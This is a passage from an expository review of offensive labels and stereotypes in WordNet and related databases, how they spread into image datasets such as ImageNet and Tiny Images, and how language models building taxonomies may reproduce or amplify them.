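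Finally, they counted how many names in this filtered set had a marker of either type. The last column of the table is a rough correction that assumes 72% of the names in each database are relevant, including all the marked ones.

| Database | Names containing a contentious term | Marked | Share marked | Share if 72% are relevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Princeton WordNet | 117 | 11 | 9% | 13% |
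| Open Dutch WordNet | 79 | 10 | 13% | 18% |
| Wikidata | 657 | 21 | 3% | 4% |
| Getty thesaurus | 91 | 14 | 15% | 21% |

The raw shares make the marking look worse than it is, because they count names used in a harmless sense as unmarked even though those names don't need a warning. About 28% of the entries are irrelevant in this way. The corrected shares are also approximate. They assume that 72% of entries are relevant, but that figure is an average over all four databases, and the check covered only 40 entries from Princeton WordNet. The check also included entries where the term appeared only in a description, while the table counts only names. The true rate for WordNet's lemmas could be well above or below 72%.

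The error would have to be very large to change the conclusion, though. If half of the relevant lemmas in Princeton WordNet were marked, only 22 of the 117 lemmas (19%) could be relevant. The hand-linked entries are better evidence because people chose them for their meaning. Of the 261 hand-linked entries across the four databases, 31 had an implicit marker and 36 had an explicit one, so at least 74% had no marker.

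A missing marker is more serious for some terms than for others. The museum guide covers slurs, but also "Western" and "ethnic group". It advises care with "ethnic group" because people mostly use it for minorities. So not all of the 106 unmarked lemmas in Princeton WordNet are slurs, and some would need only a usage note.

Nearly a third of the implicit markers indicate that a term is offensive. Others indicate that it is historical or informal, that it is based on a stereotype, or that people use it for themselves, and some include a recommended alternative. Each database has its own explicit markers. Wikidata can classify an entry as an instance of "pejorative", the Getty thesaurus has a value called "AvoidUse", and Open Dutch WordNet has fields for connotation and for old-fashioned words. A program that combines several databases would have to handle each system separately and ignore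 irrelevant values of the same properties, such as the Getty's "Misspelling".

Rules against biased language don't seem to be enough to keep it out. Wikidata tells contributors to keep descriptions neutral, and the Getty tells its editors to avoid words that groups of people may find offensive. The Getty thesaurus, which has professional editors, had the highest share of marked names, and Wikidata had the lowest. The editors may account for this difference, but the two databases also cover very different subjects.

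A contentious label usually can't be replaced with a better one from the same entry, because the entry rarely contains one. Among the hand-linked entries in Wikidata and the Getty thesaurus, Nesterov and colleagues found only one with a contentious preferred label and a recommended replacement among its alternatives. This was the Wikidata entry for "Berbers", which also listed "Amazigh". Volunteers have since made "Amazigh" the preferred label, but they changed another entry in the opposite direction, from "enslaved person" to "slave". Because of such edits, any count of Wikidata labels goes out of date fairly soon.

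### Bias in glosses and examples

A contentious term can also appear in the entry for an unrelated word. Princeton WordNet illustrates the verb "roam" with the sentence "The gypsies roamed the woods", which uses a name that many Roma reject and repeats the stereotype that they are wanderers. A filter on category names would miss this, because the verb itself is harmless. Open Dutch WordNet defines soul music as music that originated with Black people, but uses an outdated and offensive word for them.

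In their filtered set, Nesterov and colleagues counted 370 potentially problematic definitions and examples in Princeton WordNet and 233 in the Dutch one. In both databases, that is more than the number of contentious lemmas. The 72% applies here as well, so the real totals are probably lower. The counts are high partly because definitions often repeat the word they define. For instance, WordNet's gloss for a collective name for people with intellectual disabilities reuses the same outdated adjective, so a reader doesn't learn what the word means or that it is now an insult.

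This text matters for taxonomies because programs read it. Chen and colleagues got much better results when they gave their model WordNet's own glosses, and other methods put definitions into the prompt. A stereotype in a gloss can therefore reach a model even if every category name is inoffensive. Nesterov and colleagues counted such texts but did not test their effect on a model, so their figures measure exposure rather than harm.

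McCrae and colleagues examined the pronouns in the definitions of the Open English Wordnet's 2023 edition, leaving out example sentences, and found 1,069 uses of masculine pronouns and 164 of feminine ones. Most referred to someone whose sex was clear from the entry. But 181 of the masculine pronouns referred to a person who could be of either sex, as in the definition of a researcher as "a scientist who devotes himself to doing research". Only two feminine pronouns did, referring to a shopper and a teacher.

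Definitions of women's roles were also shorter. In Princeton WordNet 3.1 they averaged 8.1 words, compared with 9.6 for men's roles and 9.5 for roles open to both. Length alone is weak evidence of bias, and McCrae and colleagues accept that "a female actor" is an efficient and complete definition of "actress". The editors' choice of which word to treat as basic is stronger evidence. Princeton WordNet defined a horseman as "a man skilled in equitation" but a horsewoman as "a woman horseman", so a reader has to look up "horseman" to learn what a horsewoman does.

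The links had a similar fault. "Policeman" and "police officer" shared a synset, and "policewoman" was a hyponym of it, which made a policewoman a kind of policeman. "Alumnus", "alumna" and "graduate" also shared a synset, although replacing "alumna" with "alumnus" changes the meaning. McCrae and colleagues found 395 other synsets in Princeton WordNet whose words made a person's sex clear but whose links didn't record it. A program that relied on the hierarchy to find words for women or men would have missed them, much as a program that relies on usage tags misses insults marked only in their glosses.

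Some of the imbalance comes from the world the database describes. The 2024 edition of the Open English Wordnet has 6,778 names of individual men and 845 of individual women, counting different names for the same person separately. The definitions for men and women are about equally long. McCrae and colleagues point out that societies long excluded women from the positions that would have made them famous enough to be included. Editors can easily change a pronoun, but they can't correct this imbalance by rewording entries. The developers have since revised many of the entries with gendered wording.

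### From English into other languages

Chen and colleagues' experiments show how the English links carry over into other languages. To build test taxonomies in nine other languages, they took pieces of English WordNet and kept only the synsets that had a counterpart in the other language and were still connected to the top. The remaining words were in languages such as French, Polish and Chinese, but the English editors had chosen every parent. The models scored lower in all nine languages than in English. One reason may be that the English hierarchy fits other languages poorly, but the researchers also note that language models for other languages are generally weaker, and the test sets differed in size, so the scores can't establish the cause.

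German has separate words for a male police officer, "Polizist", and a female one, "Polizistin". If a German wordnet copied Princeton's arrangement and matched "Polizist" to the synset containing "policeman", a female officer would again be classified as a kind of male officer. The 2024 edition of the Open English Wordnet has separate synsets for male and female officers, and McCrae and colleagues plan to contribute them to the international index that links wordnets. The German words could then link to their French equivalents, "policier" and "policière", without going through a category for men.

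Slurs can spread between languages through the same links. Choo and Bond attached a Japanese insult for Chinese people to English WordNet's synset for offensive names for the same group (number 09698337 in version 3.0). This helps detect abuse because a moderator can collect the insults from every linked language at once. But a taxonomy built from any of those languages can also contain a category that consists only of an insult.

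Warnings about a word in one language aren't always carried over to its translations. The Getty thesaurus has a note in English that "Pygmy" is considered pejorative as the name of a culture, but the entry's preferred Dutch label, "Pygmee", is unmarked. In all the material Nesterov and colleagues examined, only 19 entries had an implicit marker in Dutch. Explicit tags should be easier to share between languages. WordNet's three categories for offensive words have numbers in the international index, so the editors of any linked wordnet could use the same tags.

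Even within one language, a word may be marked as offensive in one entry but not in another. Open Dutch WordNet marks an insulting word for a gay man as pejorative and offensive in synset eng-30-10076033-n but lists it without a marker in eng-30-10182913-n. BabelNet, an online dictionary that combines many sources, displays the words of the second synset, including three offensive ones, as ordinary synonyms for homosexuality, with no warning.

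Translating a list of offensive words produces different errors. Hurtlex, a multilingual list of words used to hurt people, began as an Italian collection and was translated partly by machine. Choo and Bond compared the Japanese version, which has 5,428 entries, with their own list of 1,688 Japanese words. Only 154 words were in both. Hurtlex lacked many native Japanese expressions, and 758 of its entries weren't in Japanese script. It also included the Japanese for "chicken meat", probably because "chicken", in the sense of "coward", was translated too literally. A program using that list would flag harmless text about food and miss a good deal of real abuse.

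## What happened when WordNet's labels were attached to pictures of people

The best-documented case of WordNet's harmful labels spreading to other systems involves photographs. In the 2000s, researchers who wanted computers to recognise everyday things needed a long list of them, and WordNet's nouns were free. They used each noun as a search term, downloaded the resulting pictures, and labelled them with that noun. Programs trained on these collections could then apply the labels to new pictures, including those of people.

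### From nouns to labels

The simplest version of this process produced 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset from 2006. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman describe using a program to search seven image search engines for each of WordNet's roughly 75,000 non-abstract nouns. The search terms included slurs because nouns for kinds of people count as non-abstract, even when they are insulting. After eight months, and after removing duplicates, the team had 79,302,017 pictures, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels so that the whole collection fitted on one hard disk. The team considered the dataset too big for existing methods of removing pictures that didn't match their labels. A program could label a new picture by finding the most similar ones in the collection and copying their labels.

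ImageNet followed in 2009 and was built more carefully. Its makers also sent WordNet's nouns to search engines, but they first removed every synset whose gloss contained "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the pictures. Each worker saw a label, its WordNet definition and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on the ones that matched. According to Yang and colleagues, more than 50,000 workers checked over 160 million candidates. The finished dataset had 21,841 categories, 2,832 of them for people.

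The workers judged whether a picture fitted a label, not whether anyone should apply that label to a person. A worker given the label "failure" and a page of photographs could only decide who looked like a failure. The ImageNet team required more agreement between workers for categories that were hard to judge, but there were so many candidates that some pictures passed anyway. Yang and colleagues also suspect that workers were inclined to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture matched a label. Search engines made the problem worse by returning the most distinctive pictures for each word. For "Bahamian", these mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

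Crawford and Paglen describe some cruel results in *Excavating AI* (2019). A child in sunglasses was labeled "failure, loser", and a woman asleep on a plane was labeled "snob". Assistant and associate professors had separate categories, although a photograph of someone's face doesn't show their academic rank. ImageNet copied WordNet's links as well as its words. "Bisexual" was under "sensualist", so the hierarchy classified every bisexual person as a sensualist. The keyword filter could not catch this stereotyped placement because it checked glosses, not links.

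These categories were public for ten years but attracted little attention. Most research used only the 1,000 categories of an annual ImageNet competition, and just three of those are for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

### ImageNet Roulette

In 2019 Crawford, a researcher, and Paglen, an artist, drew attention to the other categories with ImageNet Roulette, the viral app whose insulting labels Barber traced to WordNet. They trained a classifier only on ImageNet's person categories, leaving out proper nouns. When someone uploaded a photograph, a face detector passed any faces it found to the classifier, and the app returned the photograph with a labeled box around each face. Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019) reports that some people got "woman" or "person", others got labels as specific as "microeconomist", and many got racist ones.

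A classifier of this kind assigns the closest match from its list of labels, even when that match is poor. It has no way to indicate that a face doesn't show whether someone is a microeconomist. All its labels were categories of people, and the ImageNet team later judged more than half of them unsuitable, so some users were bound to receive insulting labels.

In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls the project a provocation. It showed that a program could describe a stranger with an insult that lexicographers had recorded decades earlier. But Crawford and Paglen kept the offensive categories on purpose, and nobody seems to have published a count of how often the app used them. The project therefore provides little evidence of how often ordinary image-recognition products, many of which never used these categories, made the same mistake.

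ImageNet's clean-up began before the app came out, so the app did not prompt it. Yang and colleagues began their review in September 2018 and disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. They published a summary on 17 September 2019, the month the app was in the news, so the publicity may have affected when they announced the work.

### What the keyword filter missed

Twelve graduate students reviewed the person categories using sheets that gave each synset's number, words and gloss, and rated each category 2 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 0 for offensive. They flagged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories (56%) as offensive or sensitive. The flagged categories contained 600,040 pictures, about half of the total for all person categories.

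The 1,593 flagged categories aren't necessarily slurs, and most seem to have been marked sensitive rather than offensive. Yang and colleagues write in their summary that they went on to test 2,394 categories marked safe or sensitive. If those were all the safe and sensitive categories, the students had marked the other 438 as offensive. Since 1,239 were safe, 1,155 must have been sensitive, nearly three quarters of the flagged total.

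These numbers are approximate. The students had instructions to err on the side of caution, and every row of the sheet started at 0, so any row a student skipped would have counted as offensive. The distinction between the two unsafe groups, offensive and sensitive, was also unclear. The instructions give "thief" as an example of a sensitive label, but the published summary counts negative descriptions of people, such as "racist", as offensive. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the students agreed with each other.

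Still, several hundred offensive categories had evidently passed the 2009 filter. It searched for four words in the warnings written by WordNet's editors, so it missed categories that had no warning or a differently worded one. Yang and colleagues also found offensive synonyms in some of the synsets that the filter had kept.

Fixing all of this would not have helped with the sensitive labels, which were the larger group. WordNet defines a traitor as "someone who betrays his country by committing treason". That gloss needs no warning, because the word is acceptable and the definition is accurate. A keyword filter finds only words that lexicographers consider insulting, so it misses words like "traitor" that become insulting when a program attaches them to somebody's photograph.

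### Inoffensive labels that a photograph can't support

The 1,239 remaining categories were called "safe" because their names were unlikely to offend, but many still made no sense as labels for pictures. A photograph rarely shows whether someone is a "philanthropist", for example.

To find categories like this, Yang and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate how easily each one brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). They mixed in questions with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "agnostic", and discarded the ratings of workers who got too many of these wrong. Each category received an average of about nine ratings. "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "hobbyist" 1.20, and the median was 2.60. Only 158 categories, fewer than 6% of the original person categories, scored 4 or more, and the team recommended using only those to train programs.

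Yang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their test. A word can be easy to picture even if nobody could tell from a photograph that it applies. "Daughter" got a perfect 5, probably because raters thought of a daughter they knew, but a daughter looks like any other girl or woman. The pictures for "mother" were mostly of women holding children. A program trained on them could easily learn to label any woman with a baby, such as an aunt or a nurse, as a mother and to miss mothers photographed alone.

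They also checked whether these categories were hard for programs to recognise. They trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories, with 700 pictures of each, and tested it on 200 more. It was right 63.8% of the time for categories that were easy to picture and 53.0% for the rest. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, so the classifier did well even on categories that people found hard to picture.

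The category "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, helps to explain this. It scored only 2.5 for ease of picturing, yet the classifier got 89% of its test pictures right. Many of the pictures were of ancient artefacts, and some had no people in them. The classifier had learned what search engines return for the word, and it did well on the test because the test pictures came from the same searches. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought "ancient" was one of the better categories.

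High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a system has grounds to apply a label to someone. One ImageNet photograph, labeled "kleptomaniac", shows a young woman lying on a beach towel. The word is harmless in a dictionary, but attaching it to her photograph amounts to accusing her of compulsive theft without evidence. A psychiatrist who knew a patient's history might have good reason to use the same label.

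The distinction between recording a label and assigning it also applies to text. A taxonomy that lists "kleptomaniac" as a kind of person only records a category, but a program that uses the taxonomy to sort customers or job applicants assigns that category to individuals. Whoever reviews the taxonomy may not know that anyone will use it that way.

### The end of Tiny Images

In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) were the first to search the categories of Tiny Images for slurs and count the pictures under each. VentureBeat reported that nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with one racial slur, and that other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". Those two labels are serious accusations against the person pictured, and nobody had checked whether they were true.

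Prabhu and Birhane call this inheritance of bad labels the "WordNet effect". They also found it in a third dataset, Tencent ML-Images, which has about 18 million pictures. At least 315 of the 1,593 categories that the ImageNet team had flagged were still in it, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy".

They recommended that the creators of Tiny Images remove the offensive categories, as the ImageNet team had done. Instead, the creators withdrew the whole dataset at the end of June 2020, apologised, and asked other researchers to delete their copies. In a letter quoted by Fox News, they blamed an automated procedure that "relied on nouns from WordNet". They explained that there were too many pictures to inspect, and that the pictures were so small that people would struggle to make out what they showed.

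Crawford and Paglen, writing the year before about other collections that had disappeared from the web, argue that when a dataset is withdrawn, programs trained on it continue to work as before, but researchers can no longer trace where the programs' labels came from. This seems a good reason to keep a restricted copy for auditors, though not to leave slurs and strangers' photographs on a public website.

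### Is it enough to remove the worst labels?

Crawford and Paglen don't believe deleting offensive terms can solve the problem. They object to the assumption behind the categories, that a person's character or identity is visible in a picture. They compare it to physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from the face and body. When the ImageNet team announced its plans, Crawford and Paglen told The Art Newspaper (2019) that they might disagree about how far "technical de-biasing" could go, but applauded the team for taking a first step.

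In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) concluded that the cleaned dataset still had a fault they call "automated essentialism", which means treating identity as something fixed that a program can read from an image. The 158 surviving categories include both "president" and "ex-president", as well as "friend" and "stranger", which describe a relationship to somebody outside the picture. Luccioni and Crawford report that the category "rapper" contained only Black men. In Yang and colleagues' less uniform sample, annotators recorded dark skin in 66.4% of the pictures of rappers, compared with an average of 6.2% across the 139 categories they checked.

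Luccioni and Crawford also found upsetting pictures in supposedly safe categories, such as graphic photographs of childbirth and candid ones of people asleep on trains. The students had judged only whether words and definitions were offensive, although Luccioni and Crawford describe them as judging images. The students were also instructed not to worry about whether a label could be seen in a picture. The "safe" label therefore didn't cover a category's photographs, or whether the people in them had agreed to be there.

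The ImageNet team had already conceded much of this. Yang and colleagues cautioned that "safe" describes only the word. They also asked whether "basketball player" should be replaced by "person interacting with a basketball", and whether "bridegroom" depends too heavily on cultural assumptions. But they maintain that labelling people is sometimes justified, for example in a safety system that looks for swimmers, and that the ethics have to be settled separately for each application.

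The swimmer is a good counterexample to a blanket objection, because whether someone is in the water is visible and saying so implies nothing about what kind of person they are. The critics seem to be right about labels such as "stranger" and "kleptomaniac", and removing slurs doesn't answer them. Judging each application separately is sensible, but the makers of a general dataset can't do it because they don't know what everyone who downloads the data will build. At most they can leave out labels that would be justified in few applications, which is roughly what the ImageNet team did.

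### The old labels are still in use

ImageNet released its cleaned version in 2021. In an update notice that March, the team said it had removed 2,702 person categories. However, Luccioni and Crawford counted 21,841 categories in the whole dataset before the update and 19,167 after, a difference of 2,674. Yang and colleagues' figures imply the same difference. The 1,000 competition categories stayed the same. In July 2026, the 2021 update was still the latest news on ImageNet's home page.

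ImageNet pictures often belonged to several categories, so deleting a category didn't always delete its pictures. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 pictures from removed categories that were still in the dataset under other labels. Many of these labels were harmless, such as "singer" for pictures from "songstress", but others were more troubling, such as "G-string" for pictures from "cover girl".

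The bigger problem is that few developers seem to have switched to the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 image-recognition models in a popular public library, all trained on some version of the full ImageNet. Only one had used the cleaned 2021 release, while 62 had used the original categories, either from the 2011 release or from Google's and Microsoft's own copies. Most of the models date from before the cleaned version was widely available, but of the 20 trained after its release, 19 had used something else.

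A model trained on the old labels may never output insulting ones such as "failure", because developers generally use the full ImageNet for a first round of training and then retrain the model on the categories they need. Luccioni and Crawford did not test the models' output, and they could not count commercial systems that used the data privately.

Machine learning has no standard procedure for retiring a dataset. Creators often withdraw one without explaining why or telling people to stop using it, according to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), and withdrawn datasets still appear in peer-reviewed papers. The original ImageNet is also easy to find. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, hosts a copy of the 2011 release with all 21,841 categories, under the name *imagenet 22k wds*. Users must first accept ImageNet's terms, and the description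 warns that a number of the categories since removed were offensive or sensitive. The copy was downloaded 2,548 times in one month in early 2026.

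## How a language model comes to propose a harmful category name

The harmful labels in the image datasets came from a list of WordNet's nouns. A language model that builds a taxonomy can put a group of people under an insulting parent category even if it never sees such a list. It may have learned the link from its general training text, or from WordNet itself if developers trained it further on WordNet's hierarchy. Insulting terms may also be in the prompt or in the documents the model has to sort. Benchmarks that use WordNet as the answer key contribute indirectly, because models score higher when they agree with it. Researchers have also started using models to suggest new links for a wordnet, which could introduce a model's mistakes into the source itself.

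### Reproduction and amplification

Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 labels in a source are harmful, or 3%. A model that learned from this source then proposes new labels. If 3% of those are harmful, the model has reproduced the problem. If 6% are, it has amplified it. When s is the harmful share of the source and o the harmful share of the output, the amplification factor is

A = o / s

The factor is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. A factor between 0 and 1 means the model still passes on some harmful labels, but a smaller share than in the data it learned from.

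A study has to use the same rule to measure the share of harmful labels in the source and in the model's output. Yang and colleagues flagged 56% of ImageNet's person categories, and a list of slurs would have flagged far fewer. A study that used one of these rules for the source and the other for the output could find almost any ratio between the two shares.

Taxonomy expansion keeps everything in the seed taxonomy, so the output share should cover only the added labels. If a program adds 200 labels to the 1,000 above, and 12 of the new ones are harmful, the harmful share of the whole taxonomy rises only from 3% to 3.5%, even though 6% of the additions are harmful.

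Small samples can mislead too. A model that merely reproduces a 3% share of harmful labels will, by chance, produce six or more in a batch of 100 about 8% of the time. The factor also counts an insulting parent label only once, whether it has one child or several hundred.

### General training text

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of ordinary text, from which it learns which words go together. Chen and colleagues showed how much a taxonomy builder relies on this stage. They compared RoBERTa with a copy of the same network that started from random values, training both on WordNet in the same way. On the pieces of WordNet set aside for tuning, the ordinary RoBERTa scored 67.4 out of 100 and the random copy 29.3. More than half of RoBERTa's score therefore came from its earlier training on ordinary text, and prejudices in that text could reach the taxonomy the same way.

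Slurs and stereotypes were easy to find in older systems trained on such text. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) examined three public collections of word vectors, one trained on about 100 billion words of Google News and two on text from the web. Its program grouped common American first names by the similarity of their vectors, then listed the words unusually close to each group. The program had no information about race, age or sex, but the groups divided largely along those lines. In the news vectors, the words closest to one group of names included "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported". In one of the web collections, they included a racial slur. A model can evidently learn to connect a slur with a group of people without being given a dictionary, though closeness between vectors does not establish that the model treats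 one thing as a kind of another.

Sentence-completion tests bear more directly on that claim. In *HONEST*, Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021) had BERT and GPT-2 models fill the gap in sentences such as "The woman is known as a ___". They combined 28 words for men and women with 15 sentence patterns to make 420 sentences in each of six languages. They then looked up the models' answers in Hurtlex, the multilingual list of hurtful words, and found that 4.3% of the completions were hurtful. About 9% of the completions for women referred to sexual promiscuity, and about 4% of the completions for men referred to homosexuality.

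The share of hurtful answers depends heavily on how many answers one takes from the model. For the basic English BERT, 1.2% of first answers were hurtful, compared with 3.6% of the top twenty. For one French model, the share was higher among first answers (18.6%) than among the top twenty (7.1%). A taxonomy program that accepts only the first answer could behave quite differently from one that collects a list of candidates and uses another program to select from them.

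Hurtlex is also imprecise, as its Japanese version showed. In this test it probably missed insults, because the Italian list contains many only in the masculine. But it also counted words for sexual orientation as hurtful. Nozza and colleagues accept that sentences with these words need not hurt anyone, but argue that a model still shouldn't give them as its first answer to a general question about a man.

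Other researchers have since run similar tests. *FairBelief* (2024) reports that models often completed "Women should" with housework, motherhood or looks, and sometimes described queer people as sex workers. These findings relied on group discussion of each model's top ten answers. The sentence patterns in *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) include "[Identity] man is a ___", which is almost a direct prompt for a hypernym.

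The HONEST percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT and GPT-2 had none of the safety training that developers give today's chat models. The tests also have the model complete a sentence about a person, whereas a taxonomy program has it identify what kind of thing a word names, often with a definition provided.

### Fine-tuning on WordNet's links

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. In *TaxoLLaMA*, Moskvoretskii, Neminova and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on pairs of hyponyms and hypernyms from WordNet 3.0. Each training item contains a word, its WordNet gloss, a request for the word's hypernyms, and WordNet's answer. For "tiger", whose gloss describes a large striped cat of Asian forests, the answer is "big cat".

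The direction of these questions affects which harmful labels the model learns to offer as categories. The correct answer is always a word with at least one narrower term beneath it in WordNet. Most slurs have none, so they can appear in a question but hardly ever as the answer. For example, a question made from the synset of insulting names for Germans would train the model to answer "German". The model would learn that the slur names a kind of German, but not to offer the slur as a category.

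In fine-tuning on hypernym pairs, WordNet's link from "bisexual" to the insulting parent category "sensualist" would become an item with "sensualist" as the right answer, and the training would reward the model for giving it. Such fine-tuning is therefore more likely to pass on stereotyped placements than slurs.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose the links at random and used 44,772 items to train the full version of the model. Their description of the sampling includes no step for removing offensive entries. Augello and McCrae (2025), in *Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models*, count 84,428 hypernym links in Princeton WordNet. If the sampling was even, a given bad link had roughly a one in two chance of being in the training set.

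The resulting model, TaxoLLaMA, set new records on 11 of 16 tests of taxonomy-related tasks. On two of those tasks, about 75% of its errors were answers that were too broad, which its makers attribute to overfitting to WordNet's structure. Such errors are probably fairly safe for labels about people, since "person" is a better parent for "bisexual" than "sensualist" is. But its makers also warn of "hypernymy hallucination", in which the model invents words or categories, so removing every harmful link from the training data would not guarantee harmless output.

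The paper's ethics statement mentions only biases left over from LLaMA-2's general training, and suggests that users could apply the method to a less biased model. That might reduce the biases from general training, but it would not affect "sensualist", because that link comes from WordNet and the fine-tuning would teach it to any model.

Nobody seems to have traced WordNet's harmful links through this kind of training. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied a similar resource, ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge that includes volunteers' statements as well as expert sources such as WordNet. They collected more than 100,000 of its statements about 329 targets, such as nationalities, religions and professions. One statement links "lawyer" to "dishonest". They turned each statement into a sentence, masked the group's name, and ran two classifiers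 on it, one for sentiment (whether the wording was positive or negative) and one for regard (how favourably it presented the group). They counted compliments as well as insults, because "British people are brilliant" also generalises about everyone in a group.

The researchers then tested COMeT, an early GPT model that others had fine-tuned on ConceptNet to add new statements to it. They had COMeT generate about 112,000 statements about the same targets. Finally, they removed every statement that either program had classed as positive or negative from the ConceptNet data and trained COMeT again. The table gives the share of statements that were not neutral. People judged a sample of the generated statements for neutrality and validity.

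| Statements | Not neutral by sentiment | Not neutral by regard | Not neutral according to people | Quality score from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConceptNet | 4.5% | 3.4% | – | – |
| COMeT | 37.4% | 21.8% | 44.2% | 55.8 |
| COMeT, trained on filtered data | 36.8% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 49.9 |

Dividing the second row by the first gives amplification factors of about eight for sentiment and six for regard. Mehrabi and colleagues don't make this calculation, and the comparison isn't fair, because contributors to ConceptNet wrote what occurred to them, while COMeT had to give ten answers for every target on each of 34 relations. One of those relations is "causes", and it is hard to say what an entire nationality causes without judging it. The difference in questions may explain much of the gap.

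The filtering experiment is more informative, because removing the biased statements in ConceptNet should have made a large difference if they were COMeT's main source of bias. Removing them made almost no difference by the two programs' measures and a modest one by people's judgement. Most of the bias probably came from the model's general training, or from ConceptNet statements that the programs wrongly classified as neutral. The sentiment program found 26% of the ConceptNet statements that people considered prejudiced, and the regard program found 70%. About two thirds of the statements that the regard program flagged as prejudiced were false alarms.

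A simple search for loaded words did worse than either, finding only about 10% of the prejudiced statements. Similarly, a keyword filter at ImageNet missed hundreds of offensive categories. These results also suggest that cleaning up a lexical resource may not be enough when the model has already picked up the same prejudices elsewhere. The cleaning also lowered the quality score of COMeT's statements by about six points.

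### Terms and glosses in the prompt

A model with no special training on WordNet can still receive WordNet's labels in the prompt. *CodeTaxo* (Zeng, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents the seed taxonomy to GPT-4o as a short computer program in which each category is an object with a name, description, parent and list of children. The new term starts with no parent, and the model must write the line of code that gives it one. The instructions forbid any category not already in the taxonomy.

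To keep the prompt short, CodeTaxo uses a smaller language model to compare the new term's name and gloss with those of every existing category, and includes only the most similar half. The most similar categories also serve as worked examples, each with its correct parent.

This filter selects entries by similarity, which does not in itself exclude slurs. If the new term is a neutral name for an ethnic group, the most similar entries are likely to include other names for the same people, and WordNet's glosses for the insulting ones mention the same ancestry. The model would then be given the slur as a possible parent, and perhaps the slur's own link as an example of a correct one. Zeng and colleagues don't report how their system handles such terms. A safety-trained model might well ignore the slur, especially if the gloss marks it as offensive.

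A term's gloss, or definition, also influences which parent the model chooses. On the small WordNet hierarchies, with one worked example in the prompt, CodeTaxo chose WordNet's parent 74.5% of the time with definitions and 66.4% without them. But with an ordinary English prompt in place of code, adding definitions lowered accuracy on a larger science taxonomy from 59.7% to 54.8%. Definitions affected the model's choices in both cases, so a stereotype in a definition could affect them too.

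The wording of a gloss can even appear in a model's answer. Augello and McCrae trained TaxoLLaMA to find broader terms for adjectives and gave it "extant", which the Open English Wordnet defines as "still in existence". The expected answer was "real", but the model returned "existent", which they attribute to the definition's vocabulary. This was harmless because the two words are synonyms. But Nesterov and colleagues found outdated names for groups of people in the glosses of ordinary words, and a model could copy one of those in the same way.

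### Benchmarks that reward WordNet's answer

A benchmark affects which version of a model developers keep, because they choose the one with the best score, but it doesn't put any labels into the model. Suppose that 3 of 100 test terms have a demeaning parent in WordNet. One version of a model gives WordNet's parent for 80 terms, including those three, so it scores 80. A second version gives the same answers except that it finds a fair parent for each of the three, so it scores 77, and the developers would keep the first version.

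Chen and colleagues selected their models in this way, trying three learning rates and keeping the one whose model agreed best with WordNet on the tuning set. Zeng and colleagues' accuracy measure likewise counts only the recorded parent as correct. They also report Wu and Palmer similarity, which gives partial credit for a nearby category. A model that replaced an insulting parent with that parent's own hypernym would still lose credit on this measure, but less than on accuracy.

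The pressure to repeat harmful links is probably weak in practice. WordNet's editors tagged only about 50 words as offensive, and even if the true number is many times higher, a few such terms in a test set would hardly change the average score. A model would therefore score about the same whether it repeated every harmful link in the test or corrected them all.

WordNet's answer isn't always clearly right, even for harmless words. One of Chen and colleagues' models put "good faith" under "sincerity", where WordNet has it under "honesty". The researchers checked several dictionaries and couldn't tell which was correct, but the model's answer still counted as wrong. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found similar problems in two taxonomies of academic subjects, one of which puts "olfactory toxicity in fish" under "neuroscience". They asked ChatGPT to choose between the official parents and the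 ones TaxoLLaMA predicted, and it mostly chose neither.

### Naming groups of documents

Some taxonomies start from documents instead of a list of terms. A program sorts customer reviews or complaints into groups, and a language model gives each group a name. A harmful label can then come from the people who wrote the documents, even if WordNet isn't involved.

Mukku, Nanda and Pyati (2026), in *TaxCE*, describe an Amazon system that builds a taxonomy from documents. A language model extracts the main points from each document, and a program groups similar points together. A more capable model then identifies the distinct ideas in each group, merges duplicates, and writes specific topics with definitions. It arranges these under broader topics, which it also names. The researchers tested the system on product reviews, complaints to the American consumer finance regulator, and questions about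 the Ubuntu operating system.

Suppose many customers of a bank complain about the accents of its telephone staff. A model could name this group of complaints "Unintelligible foreign agents" or "Difficulty understanding phone support". Both names cover the same complaints, but the first makes the customers' view of the staff part of the bank's records. Anyone who later sorts a new complaint into that category repeats the judgement, perhaps about an employee with no accent.

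Mukku and colleagues warn of "culturally skewed category names" and of taxonomies that leave out minority views. They advise companies to check for both. But their own tests could not detect either problem. One of their three measures, granularity, takes each point s from the set of extracted points S, finds the most similar topic t at the bottom of the taxonomy, and averages the similarities:

G = (100 / |S|) × Σ max cos(s, t)

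A topic name that repeats the customers' wording should have a vector close to theirs, so this measure doesn't favour a more neutral name and may well penalise it. Exhaustivity, the share of points reasonably similar to at least one topic, was between 77% and 81%, so about a fifth of the points had no good match. The score would be the same if most of these points came from a small group of customers with unusual problems. Three people also rated the taxonomies for quality, usefulness and ease of navigation, but not for bias, and gave TaxCE at least 4.2 out of 5 on each.

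### From the model back into a wordnet

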